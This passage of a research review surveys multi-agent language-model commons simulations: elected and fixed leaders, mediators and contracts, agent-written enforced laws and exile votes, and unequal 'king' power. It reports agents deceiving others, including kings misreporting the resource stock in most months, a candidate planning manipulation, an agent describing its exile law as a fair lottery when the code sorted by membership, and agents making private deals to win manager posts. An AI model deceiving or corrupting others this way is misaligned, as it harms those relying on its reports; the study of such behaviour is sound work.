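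| Total catch in tons / months survived | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest | 118 / 1.9 | 179 / 4.5 | 221 / 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, deception allowed | 118 / 1.9 | 168 / 4.1 | 197 / 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1, honest | 153 / 3.5 | 178 / 5.4 | 173 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, deception allowed | 127 / 3.4 | 133 / 3.3 | 166 / 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 114 / 5.9 | 213 / 5.7 | 224 / 6.0 |
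| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deception allowed | 129 / 5.2 | 206 / 5.8 | 211 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with 20 agents, honest | 100 / 1.0 | 161 / 5.6 | 173 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with 20 agents, deception allowed | 100 / 1.0 | 134 / 3.1 | 135 / 4.0 |

With honest prompts, Gemini groups without leaders survived as long as those with elected leaders but caught little more than half as much fish. Elections in these groups seem to have corrected excessive caution rather than overfishing.

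### Was it the election or the leader's values?

Besides the vote, elected groups differed from leaderless groups in their prompts and in what happened before the first catch. Half the members of an eight-agent elected group had prompts about their values, while every member of a leaderless group had a neutral prompt. Elected groups also had an agenda to follow before their first catch. Leaderless groups made their first catch before any discussion, and leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake that month in every run.

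Groups with a fixed leader have an agenda but no election, so they help separate these explanations. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader survived longer than elected groups in all eight conditions and caught more in seven. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, they caught 221 tons, compared with 179 for elected groups. The improvement therefore did not require an election, as long as the researchers picked a prosocial leader.

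Elected leaders did better overall than fixed leaders because the fixed group includes competitive and individualistic leaders. Under competitive leaders, the stock collapsed in the first month of nearly every run, and the leaders' own catches averaged between 23 and 65 tons a month.

Elections mostly kept selfish candidates out of office. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none. Faulkner and colleagues point out that this is an advantage when a group doesn't know in advance who will lead well. But the voters had an easy choice, because selfish candidates often stated their aims openly. One individualist's agenda began with "Maximize Personal Gain" and included manipulation in its plan for quotas. A candidate that hid its motives would be a harder test. Individualists already attracted considerable support from Gemini voters in some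 conditions, particularly when the prompts allowed deception.

The comparison with a fixed prosocial leader is also somewhat unfair to elections, because losing candidates stay in the group and keep fishing, whereas a fixed leader works only with neutral agents. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type and honest prompts, the competitive candidate caught an average of 11.5 tons a month, nearly twice the sustainable share of a full lake. Competitive candidates also made catches less equal.

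Results from these groups provide some evidence that the agenda mattered apart from the candidates' own restraint. The four candidates together caught about 28 tons a month, more than their 25-ton share of a sustainable catch from a full lake. The groups still survived for 3.9 months on average, twice as long as leaderless groups. The extra restraint probably came from the four voters, who had neutral prompts but also saw the winning agenda.

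The most likely explanation is that a leader with prosocial or altruistic values proposes a reasonable quota and the other agents mostly follow it. The election helps by selecting that kind of leader. To measure the election's effect, researchers could choose the leader by lottery from the same four candidates, or give a leaderless group the same agenda without a leader's name attached, but AgentElect includes neither comparison.

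In one of the clearest examples of agents creating a new role, a group with a fixed prosocial leader agreed on a quota of 5 tons each, then set up a working group to track how quickly the fish reproduced and recommend changes. The researchers had supplied the leader, but the agents created the working group themselves. The lake still held 76 tons in the final month, though it is unclear whether the working group contributed to this, since the program already gave agents information about the stock.

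### Votes on mediators and contracts

The agents in both fisheries could ignore the result of a vote. *CoopEval* covers mediators and contracts, which can bind the agents who accept them. Its games have two or three players and no resource to deplete, but they show clearly how a binding agreement changes incentives.

In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

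A mediator is a program that follows a public plan and chooses moves for players who delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player chooses its own move, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never earns less by delegating than by defecting.

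A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. A lone defector keeps only 1 point, while the cooperator gets 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each earns 1. Cooperating now earns a player more, whatever the other player does.

In this experiment, agents vote on proposals for a mediator or a contract. Each agent drafts a proposal and votes for every draft it approves of. The program adopts the draft with the most votes, and each agent then decides whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. The researchers choose which arrangement is available and guarantee that the program will carry it out, while the agents write its terms.

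The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all with instructions to maximize their own points. In the table, 0 percent means the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent means the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| Single game with no mechanism | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
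| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% |
| Changing partners, with the records of past partners as well | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The results for changing partners are relevant to second-order free-riding. In theory, an agent needs to know about its partner's past partners to tell a selfish defection from a justified punishment. But these additional records slightly reduced cooperation, possibly because the models had trouble using so much history.

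Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 percent, which is possible because payments can leave one player better off than full cooperation would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent and was sometimes too generous.

*CoopEval* also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the average result fell to 2 percent. With repeated games against the same partner, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99 percent. Contracts and mediators can make cooperation the more profitable choice, so selecting for high earnings spreads cooperation. In the voting fishery, by contrast, copying the highest earner could encourage overfishing.

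A contract for a fishery would be harder to write. It might charge agents for every ton caught above a limit, but the limit would have to change with the fish stock, and someone would have to measure the catches. In these games, the program records every action and collects every payment without error. Agents in Rehm's simulation come closer to the fishery problem when they vote on catch limits and penalties written as code.

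## Experiments in which agents write laws that a computer enforces

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the GovSim fishery, agents write laws in Python. The simulation carries out these laws automatically, so agents can't ignore them as they can a norm they voted for. Lawmaking seems to have helped when the lake could feed everyone. When it couldn't, the groups usually voted down the laws that might have saved some of their members.

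### How a proposal becomes law

Each round has six steps:

1. The agents decide how much to catch, and the program carries out the catches.
2. They discuss the lake and possible rules in ordinary language.
3. Each agent may propose a law, amend or repeal an existing one, or pass.
4. Software runs each proposal on a copy of the simulated world, which is called a dry run. If the proposal fails, its author sees the error message and gets up to two chances to fix it.
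5. The agents vote on the valid proposals, and those with a majority become law.
6. Each agent records a memory of the round. Enacted laws run again every round until the agents amend or repeal them.

Voters normally see the program's name and author, a one-sentence summary written by the same language model, and a list of what changed in the dry run, such as a new catch limit or the removal of a member. They don't normally see the program itself. If a law has a condition that isn't yet true, the list leaves out whatever the law would do once the condition is met. This omission mattered a great deal for laws that expel members.

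### What a law can change

A law can change six things:

| Field | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `catch_cap` | The most an agent may catch in the next round |
| `account` | An agent's savings |
| `active` | Whether an agent is still in the game |
| `treasury` | The group's common savings |
| `max_agents` | The largest number of members allowed |
| `penalty_rate` | The share of any catch above the cap that the program takes back (all of it, unless a law lowers the share) |

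A law can also read the fish stock, the lake's capacity, and each agent's latest catch, total catch and time in the game. None of these fields records past violations, so it would be hard to write a law that punishes repeat offenders more heavily.

A validator checks every law against some basic limits. Changes to savings and the treasury must add up to zero, so a law can't create resources. The treasury can't go below zero, and at least one agent must stay in the game. A catch limit can't force an agent to starve. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so an agent with no savings must be allowed to catch at least 7, and one with 3 units saved must be allowed at least 4.

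The validator rejects a proposal that breaks a limit in the dry run. If an enacted law breaks one later, the validator corrects the result and informs all the agents. One group running Mistral Small 4 passed a law to top up poor members' savings, but the agent that wrote it left out the step that takes the money from the treasury. No account was low enough to trigger a payment at the time of the vote, so the dry run did not reveal the error. The validator would then cancel every payment under the law.

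Each agent needs a fixed 7 units, so five agents without savings must be allowed to catch at least 35 between them. If the lake yields less than that, catch limits alone can't save it, and the group has to use savings, remove someone or let someone starve. The agents can't all eat a little less in a bad year, as real villagers could.

### Three lakes

Rehm tested three versions of the lake. All of them start full, with a capacity of 100 units, but in two of them the capacity falls by up to 15 units a round until it reaches a floor. As in the original game, the sustainable catch from a full lake is half its capacity:

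| Lake | Final capacity | Sustainable catch at that capacity | Needed by five agents | Sum of sustainable catches over 12 rounds | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 100 | 50 | 35 | 600 | 420 |
| Tight | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 420 | 420 |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 35 | 379.5 | 420 |

In the tight lake, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortage, so the agents must start saving before any sign of hunger. The fatal lake falls about 40 units short over the whole game. It can still support four agents indefinitely, since they need exactly 28 units a round.

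That is only true if the fifth agent leaves while the lake is full. Suppose that the capacity has already fallen to 56 and nobody has any savings. If all five agents keep fishing for their 7 units, the number that the lake can support drops quickly:

| Rounds of delay | Stock | Sustainable catch | Agents it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 42 | 21 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 1 |

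One removal is enough at the start, but after two rounds the group would have to remove four members.

### Did lawmaking help?

Rehm ran the experiment with eight models, two from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini from OpenAI, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash from Alibaba, and Small 4 and Large 3 from Mistral. Each model played each version five times with laws and five times without, for 40 runs per condition. Groups without laws could still talk to each other.

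The main measure is the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Rehm calls this intact-community survival, but exile doesn't count against it, so an "intact" community could have just one member left.

| Lake | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws | At least one survivor, without laws | At least one survivor, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
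| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

In the plentiful lake, 30 runs succeeded with laws and 21 without. Rehm paired runs that had the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in three only the run without. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = .035). However, this was one of six comparisons between groups with and without laws, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. After a standard correction for this, p rises to .211, so this promising result needs repeating.

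The improvement also depended on the model. Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine additional successes. Its groups collapsed within about three rounds without laws, but four out of five succeeded with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, dropping from three successes to one. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded with or without laws. Its groups rarely overfished, but some members starved even though the lake had enough fish for everyone.

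Lawmaking also gives agents an extra step each round in which they read about the lake's mechanics and think about how to manage it. Some of the improvement could come from that step rather than from the laws. Rehm could test this by letting agents draft and vote on laws that never take effect.

There was no clear improvement in the other two lakes. In the fatal lake, only one of the 40 groups with laws got through 12 rounds without starvation.

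### What agents proposed and what they passed

Across the three lakes, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them:

| Type of law | Proposed | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 1,012 | 358 | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as payments to poor members | 641 | 150 | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the dry run | 366 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Exile, with nobody removed in the dry run | 98 | 7 | 7.1% |
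| Other | 54 | 10 | 18.5% |

More than a fifth of all proposals could remove a member, so the agents had thought of exile, but they rarely voted for it. Rehm concludes that the vote, rather than a lack of ideas, stopped these groups from saving themselves.

In the fatal lake, 118 exile proposals named the agents to be removed, and 91 of them would have removed at least two members at once. Only one of the 91 passed. Removing a single agent from a full lake would have been enough, although groups that had waited too long may have needed to remove more. Agents facing removal voted yes 6 percent of the time, and even those who would have stayed did so only 18 percent of the time.

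Agents almost always based exile laws on a general criterion, such as length of membership or position in a list, rather than naming a particular agent, and they used the dry run to find out whom the law would remove. In the fatal lake, agents without extended reasoning voted for their own exile proposals 66 percent of the time when only others would be exiled, but 19 percent of the time when they would be exiled themselves.

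Exile laws are rules about membership, which Ostrom's first principle covers, but they work differently from those in the villages she studied. In the Japanese villages, banishment was the final penalty for breaking the rules. In Rehm's fatal lake, exile is mainly a way to reduce the number of agents that need food, and the exiled agent may have done nothing wrong. Törbel dealt with limited pasture by restricting the number of cows each household could graze, so nobody had to leave.

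An exile law also changes who can vote on later laws. In Ostrom's terms, this makes it partly a constitutional rule, yet it needs only the same simple majority as a catch limit. Exile also may not be the best response to a greedy member. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, returning an outsider's catch to the lake worked better than ejecting the outsider.

### An exile law, line by line

The only law to pass that removed several named members at once in the fatal lake came from a Sonnet 4.5 group. The author called it `emergency_population_cap`. These are its working lines, with the values they would have had when the lake's capacity was 56:

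| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `sustainable_threshold = world.capacity / 2` | Sets a danger level of 28 units |
| `if world.stock < sustainable_threshold:` | Continues only if the stock is below 28 |
| `available_for_catch = max(0, world.stock - sustainable_threshold * 0.5)` | Sets aside 14 units and treats the rest as available |
| `sustainable_agents = max(1, int(available_for_catch / world.poverty_line))` | Divides the available fish by 7 and rounds down, but always keeps at least one agent |
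| `active_agents = [a for a in world.agents if a.active]` | Lists the current members |
| `if len(active_agents) > sustainable_agents:` | Checks whether there are too many |
| `active_agents.sort(key=lambda a: a.rounds_active)` | Puts the newest members first |
| `for i, agent in enumerate(active_agents):` | Goes through the list in order |
| `if i >= sustainable_agents:` | Picks out everyone after the number it can keep |
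| `agent.active = False` | Removes them |

At this capacity the law can only keep one member, although it appears to adjust the number of members to the number of fish. It applies when the stock is below 28, so setting aside 14 units leaves fewer than the 14 that two members would need at 7 units each.

The author's description also doesn't match the code. It mentions a fair lottery, but the program sorts agents by length of membership. All five had been members from the start, so they tied, and Python's sort keeps tied items in their original order. The agent who happened to be listed first therefore got to stay.

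The description also calls the limit temporary, but no line lets anyone return. A lake of 27 units with one agent taking 7 would grow to 40 units in one round and be full again in two. It could then support four agents, but it would still have only one unless that agent changed the rules.

The law passed three votes to two. All three yes votes came from agents the law would remove, including the one that wrote it, and the only agent it would keep voted no. This was the only group in the main fatal-lake condition to finish without anyone starving. It counts as a success by Rehm's measure, although four of its five members were exiled.

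Another Sonnet 4.5 group, which used extended reasoning, wrote a better version. Its law applied when the stock fell below 60 percent of capacity, and it calculated that a full lake could feed four agents. It also passed by three votes to two. The stock was still high enough that the dry run removed nobody, so voters did not see who would be removed. A member had to leave in the next round, and the group survived to the end without starvation.

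### The same law with and without a named victim

Exile laws passed more often when the voters saw no victim, but those laws may also have differed in other ways. To test whether seeing a victim made the difference, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and made small changes to it. The law lowers catch limits when the stock reaches a threshold, then removes any agent whose latest catch and savings total less than 7 units.

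Raising or lowering the threshold made the removal happen immediately or only if the stock later fell to 10 units. Changing the last step allowed the same agent to catch more instead of removing it, which gave Rehm a harmless version for comparison. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes:

| When the law acts | Approval if it removes the agent | Approval if it helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with the agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
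| Later, with no agent named | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| Later, with an added line naming the agent | 32.6% | n/a |

Support for the immediate law was about 52 percentage points lower when it removed the agent than when it helped the agent. For the later version, the difference was only 8 points. When Rehm described the lake as unable to feed five agents, removing the agent later was at least as popular as helping it later.

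Most voters noticed the removal in the later version. The one-sentence summary mentioned it, and two-thirds of the voters who saw that summary brought it up when explaining their votes. When Rehm showed voters the full program instead, 80 percent brought it up. Seeing the program made voters more cautious overall, but they still approved 35.4 percent of the later removals, compared with 4.2 percent of the immediate ones.

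A follow-up separated the effect of the delay from the effect of the name. When no one was named, 15 percent of votes supported an immediate removal and 55 percent supported a later one, so the delay mattered by itself. Naming the victim of a later removal reduced support by 39 percentage points when the voter was the victim, but by only 5.5 points when it was someone else.

Rehm treats this as evidence that how a choice is presented can matter more than the harm involved. That is partly right, but a delayed removal is also less harmful on average because it may never happen. In the full simulations, someone was later removed after 28 of the 31 enacted exile laws that named victims, but after only 24 of the 66 that named no one. A voter could reasonably prefer a law that might remove a member in a future crisis to one that will remove a member now.

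Some models reacted much more strongly than others to the timing of a removal. Haiku 4.5 approved all 60 later removals and none of the 60 immediate ones, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected almost all of both kinds.

### How a short note changed the vote

In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a simple law that permanently removed one named member. The agents had no history together, and the law never changed. Rehm varied the state of the lake, whether the victim was the voter or someone else, and a short note at the start of the prompt. The test produced 5,760 votes in total. These are the results for some of the notes:

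| Note | Approved removing another agent | Approved own removal | Approved own removal when the lake could not feed five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Look after yourself | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

In the same hopeless lake, agents voted for their own removal 2.5 percent of the time with one note and 91 percent with another. Each note is a short paragraph, although Rehm describes the difference as the effect of a single sentence. The note about community duty also praises members who accept hard rules and promises that the group's survival will reward their sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Swings this large make it hard to attribute any fixed attitude toward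 sacrifice to these models, and the problem extends well beyond this experiment.

According to the due-process note, the group could remove a member only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions. The note reduced support for removing another agent by about 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the note that the removed agent would die.

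The agents who voted no may have been following instructions, since the due-process note gave them a rule that the proposal plainly broke. The result therefore doesn't show that agents care more about procedure than about death, though it suggests that a procedural safeguard can protect members once it exists. The conditions resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions because a warning has to come first, but here the experimenter supplied them.

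Whichever note they saw, agents reported an ethical cost on more than 90 percent of ballots, even with the notes that made them much more willing to approve a removal. Asking agents whether they have ethical concerns would therefore be a poor way to predict their votes.

### Extended reasoning, a dictator and a stocked treasury

Rehm also tried three changes in the fatal lake. The first turned on extended reasoning, so that the models worked through a problem before proposing laws and making decisions. The second let a single agent enact any valid proposal without a vote. The third started the common treasury with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law.

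| Condition | Nobody starved | Average survivors at round 12 | Laws enacted per run | Exile proposals enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 2.5% | 0.45 | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |
| Treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 successful runs out of 40. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning survived by removing members, while ten of the 11 with the treasury kept all five members. The treasury's reserve of 100 units is more than twice the lake's shortfall of about 40, so these groups could survive without exiling anyone if they shared the money in time.

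All five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded, as did three Sonnet 4.5 groups and three Mistral Large 3 groups. The other five models had no successes. GPT-5.4 Nano never produced a valid proposal for spending the treasury. Having enough resources helped only when the agents could also turn them into a working law.

Groups with a dictator did less well than those with extended reasoning, even though the dictator enacted every exile proposal, and their improvement over ordinary voting could be due to chance (p = .062). They also passed far fewer laws than the groups with extended reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether concentrated power or too few laws explains their weaker results. Qwen 3.5 122B succeeded in four of its five runs with a dictator and in none with ordinary voting, which makes it even harder to generalize about dictatorship. Rehm suggests testing a dictator that uses extended reasoning.

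Acting early may also matter. All seven groups that first removed a member by round three finished without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. Healthier groups may simply have been quicker to act, but the result fits the arithmetic of the lake, since each round of delay increases the sacrifice needed.

Each of these groups consisted of five copies of one model, and each model had only five runs per condition. Because the voting rule was fixed, no group could require a larger majority for exile.

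### Separate lawmakers and laws without automatic enforcement

In some related simulations, agents live under laws that others write. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a company and its three workers over four months. The company tries to cut costs, while the workers can negotiate, strike or sue. A separate legislature, also run by a language model, reviews the lawsuits and changes the law when it finds a gap. Other modules act as judges and decide on penalties.

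The workers' average welfare score was 67.5 when the law could develop and 58.8 when there was no law. The company kept looking for new ways to exploit the workers as the legislature closed old loopholes. There were only six runs of each version and scores varied considerably, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In another version, 70 percent of the rulings and legislative decisions that favored the workers were reversed to favor the company. The workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, and the company filed about five times as many.

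This law has consequences within the simulation, and it changes in response to people's complaints. But the workers can only bring cases and hope the legislature acts. They have no vote, so the experiment doesn't test Ostrom's principle of collective choice. Enforcement also depends on a language model's judgment, whereas Rehm's program applies every law mechanically, even when the law contains mistakes.

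In *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), four of the 17 agents are legislators, and the others include citizens, a prime minister and a mediator. The researchers chose the electoral system, the constitution and the form of debate, then measured how often agents used language that suggested they were trying to hold on to power, such as proposals to silence the opposition. The score for this language fell from 1.85 with a weak constitution and open debate to 0.92 with a stronger constitution, and to 0.45 when a mediator also guided the discussion.

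The stronger constitution added principles to the prompts of the agents in power, including concern for public welfare and minorities. Some of the improvement may therefore just show that the agents followed their instructions. All three reported versions used the same electoral system, so they don't show whether a different one would have helped.

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), every agent can propose laws and vote, but nothing carries out the laws. The agents discuss legal problems involving AI and earn points when their own proposal wins, whether or not the law would work. Agents running Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87 percent of the time in groups made up only of that model, but in groups of ten different models, no model did so more than 44 percent of the time. Rehm's groups all ran on a single model, so mixed groups might vote differently on exile.

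In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. One model played all the delegates in each assembly, and none of the constitutions ever took effect. All 40 prohibited "digital slavery", about 88 percent included due process, and protection from arbitrary termination was one of the most common subjects. Rehm's agents became much less willing to remove others after reading a note about due process, but without the note they often approved the delayed removal of members who had committed no offense. Support for a right in a draft constitution may not predict how agents vote when resources run out.

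Ruan and Zhang have designed a larger system in which agents would write enforceable contracts on a blockchain, but they have not yet published results from it.

*Internal vs. External* gives one reason to let agents write rules even when no program enforces them. None of its 30 groups of deliberating agents proposed that members pay to punish one another, and in the ordinary public goods game their rules worked less well than rules produced by an outside optimization process. The researchers then changed the game so that contributing to the common pool destroyed value. The outside rules still required everyone to contribute, and now scored lowest, at 0.477. Groups with no rules scored 0.513, while agents who could see the new conditions and write their own rules scored 0.536.

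## Unequal power and rival centres of authority

In the commons that lasted, users could usually hold officials to account. Valencia's farmers, for example, elect the people who run their canals. Few simulations have tested what happens without that safeguard. The elected leaders in AgentElect could not force anyone to follow an agenda, and Rehm's dictator ruled by passing laws rather than by taking fish. Other researchers have given one agent a larger claim on the resource, or control over what its followers earn. The other agents can then try to vote that agent out or leave, if the simulation allows either.

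### Bosses and kings in the laboratory

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, studied unequal power with 280 people in 70 groups of four. (James Cox, an economist, is not the Cox whose team reviewed the design principles.) In the common-pool version, each group started with $120 in a shared fund. A player could take up to $30, in steps of $3, but each $3 was worth only $1 to the person who took it. The players then split whatever remained equally. If a player takes *z* and the whole group takes *Z*, that player earns

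*z*/3 + (120 − *Z*)/4.

A player who takes $3 from the shared money receives $1 but loses 75 cents as their share of it, for a net gain of 25 cents. The other three players lose 75 cents each. Everyone earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everyone takes the maximum.

In some groups, all four members decided at the same time. In others, a "boss" saw what the other three had taken before deciding, but had the same $30 limit. In the remaining groups, a "king" also moved last and could take everything left in the fund. Each group played only once.

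Groups of equals earned well above the minimum. Having a boss made no significant difference to how much money stayed in the fund (p = .71), but having a king reduced it sharply, to a result close to Hardin's tragedy of the commons. The paper gives the kings' average as $18.16, but its chart plots $30 minus the amount taken, so the kings seem to have taken about $48, which is $18.16 over everyone else's limit. The other three players had left them about $70.

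Kings took an average of only 63 cents in a matching game with the same possible payoffs, in which the fund started empty and players contributed their own money. Cox, Ostrom and Walker explain the difference by reciprocity. Adding money to an empty fund seems generous and taking it from a full one seems grasping, even if the fund ends up the same size, and kings treat the other players accordingly. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) also found that unequal power did more damage when people took from a fund than when they built one. *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2022) found the same pattern when people played repeatedly. Because people take from fisheries and pastures, these are more vulnerable to unequal power than resources that people build together.

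### The same hierarchy among agents

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adapts the common-pool game for language-model agents. Its simulation, SovSim, keeps the payoff formula but lasts up to 12 months. Money left in the pool doubles every month, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains after everyone has taken their share. All four agents run the same model. They cannot talk, fine one another or remove the boss or king. In another version, the king tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie about it.

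The group can take $60 a month from a full pool, or $15 each, without shrinking it. Each agent then earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20 a month. If the three "peasants" take $15 each and the king takes the remaining $75, the king earns $25 that month and nothing afterward, instead of $20 every month. A selfish king that plans ahead should therefore preserve the pool, at least until the final month.

Most kings did not. The researchers ran each of 11 models five times in each version:

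| Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 5 | Equal users | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
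| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All models, out of 55** | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| **Average months survived** | 11.7 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| **Average group earnings** | $894 | $712 | $340 | $249 |

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that the survival rate fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could misreport. Each figure is the average of the models' losses, with each loss measured against that model's own result with equal users. The conference abstract gives the largest loss as 86.7 percent because it covers only six of the models.

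The five runs of each model are not independent trials, because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely output at each step, and several produced the same result every time. The overall pattern across 11 models is more informative than any single row. When the researchers allowed more randomness, GPT-4o groups with a king survived in four runs out of five instead of all five, while GPT-4o-mini groups still failed in every run.

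A run can also count as a success when the agents empty the pool at the end. Llama's groups of equals earned $920 each, which matches everyone taking the sustainable amount for 11 months and the maximum in the last. GPT-4o's kings typically took about $15 a month, then about $75 in the last month.

The words "king" and "peasant" might have prompted the models to act out a familiar story, so the researchers replaced them with neutral labels in tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the structure of the game matters more than the titles, at least for these two models.

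The paper's comparison with people is less reliable. It describes GPT-4o as the most humanlike king because it took $17.40 in the first month and human kings supposedly took $18.16. But the paper also states that the human peasants left their king only $13.41, less than the kings supposedly took. That $13.41 appears to be what each peasant left of a $30 allowance. If human kings really took about $48, GPT-4o was far more restrained than people, and Llama-3.3-70B, which took $60, was the closest to them. Human kings also had no future months to protect, unlike the models.

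### How a king ruins the pool

Most of the models could do the necessary arithmetic. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on all 50 questions, yet as king it destroyed the pool in the first month of every run. In one run, the peasants left $78 and the king took $72. The model correctly calculated that it would earn $25.50 that month, but did not account for the remaining $6 being too little for the pool to survive.

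In other groups, the peasants did much of the damage. Peasants running o3, o4-mini and often GPT-5 reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could. If all three take $30 from a pool of $120, only $30 is left for the king. The king's right to take everything can therefore ruin the pool even if the king would have shown restraint.

Llama's peasants tried to cooperate but adjusted too slowly. In the first month they took $15 each and the king took $60, so the pool recovered only to $30. The next month the peasants cut their share to $9 each, but their total of $27 still exceeded the $15 that all four agents together could sustainably take.

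GPT-4o's groups survived partly because the king started with restraint. In one run, it took nothing in the first month, explaining that it wanted to encourage the peasants to act sustainably, and the peasants took a moderate $12 each. Gemini's groups survived even though the peasants took more than their equal share every month, because the king took less than its own. But a village that depends on a considerate king is vulnerable, because its rules would not restrain a less considerate successor.

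The only difference between a boss and a king was the $30 limit. Across the six models that the paper analyzes in most detail, groups lasted an average of 8.2 months with a boss and 4.5 with a king. This limit is closer to a catch limit with perfect enforcement than to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, to which the paper likens it. A sanction follows a violation, whereas the program made it impossible for the boss to exceed the limit. The experimenter imposed the limit, and the workers had no say in it.

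### When the king reports the stock

Kings that could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 months, across six models. Five of the six usually understated it, which would encourage the peasants to take less. But the experimenter had told kings that their announcement need not be true, and had warned the peasants of this too. The result shows that the models would use deception when the experimenter offered it, which is weaker evidence than if they had thought of it themselves.

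Lying did not clearly make the pool collapse sooner. Average survival fell from 4.5 to 3.8 months, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .34). Lying did raise the king's average share of what the peasants had left, from 56 to 65 percent. So although the 87.3 percent loss was measured in the version with misreporting, it comes mainly from the king's unlimited right to take.

Principle 4B in the review of the design principles calls for the resource to be monitored by people who answer to its users. These peasants' only monitor was the agent with the most to gain from a false report, and they had no way to remove it. SovSim therefore measures the harm that unaccountable power can do but cannot show how much accountability would help.

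### Voting a manager out

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) let agents vote on who held power. Five agents contribute tokens to a common project, and one of them is the manager. Only the manager sees what each agent gave. It can spend its own earnings to punish or reward the others, and each token it spends takes three tokens from another agent or gives it three. In the elected version, the group chooses a manager every five rounds, and the incumbent can run again.

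Groups whose agents all ran the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 8.3 percent of elections, mostly because two models took turns in the job. A good manager may deserve reelection, so low turnover is not necessarily a failure. Agents running Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 percent of decisions when they had no manager and could not talk, but in every decision under a manager. These figures count any contribution above zero, however small. Fixed managers produced more cooperation than elected ones, so the benefit does not seem to have come from the voters' power to dismiss a manager.

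Paying the manager encouraged corruption in elections. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, agents running five of the six models made private deals to win or keep the position, compared with only two of the models without a salary. Voters who sell their support have less reason to judge a manager on how it treats the group.

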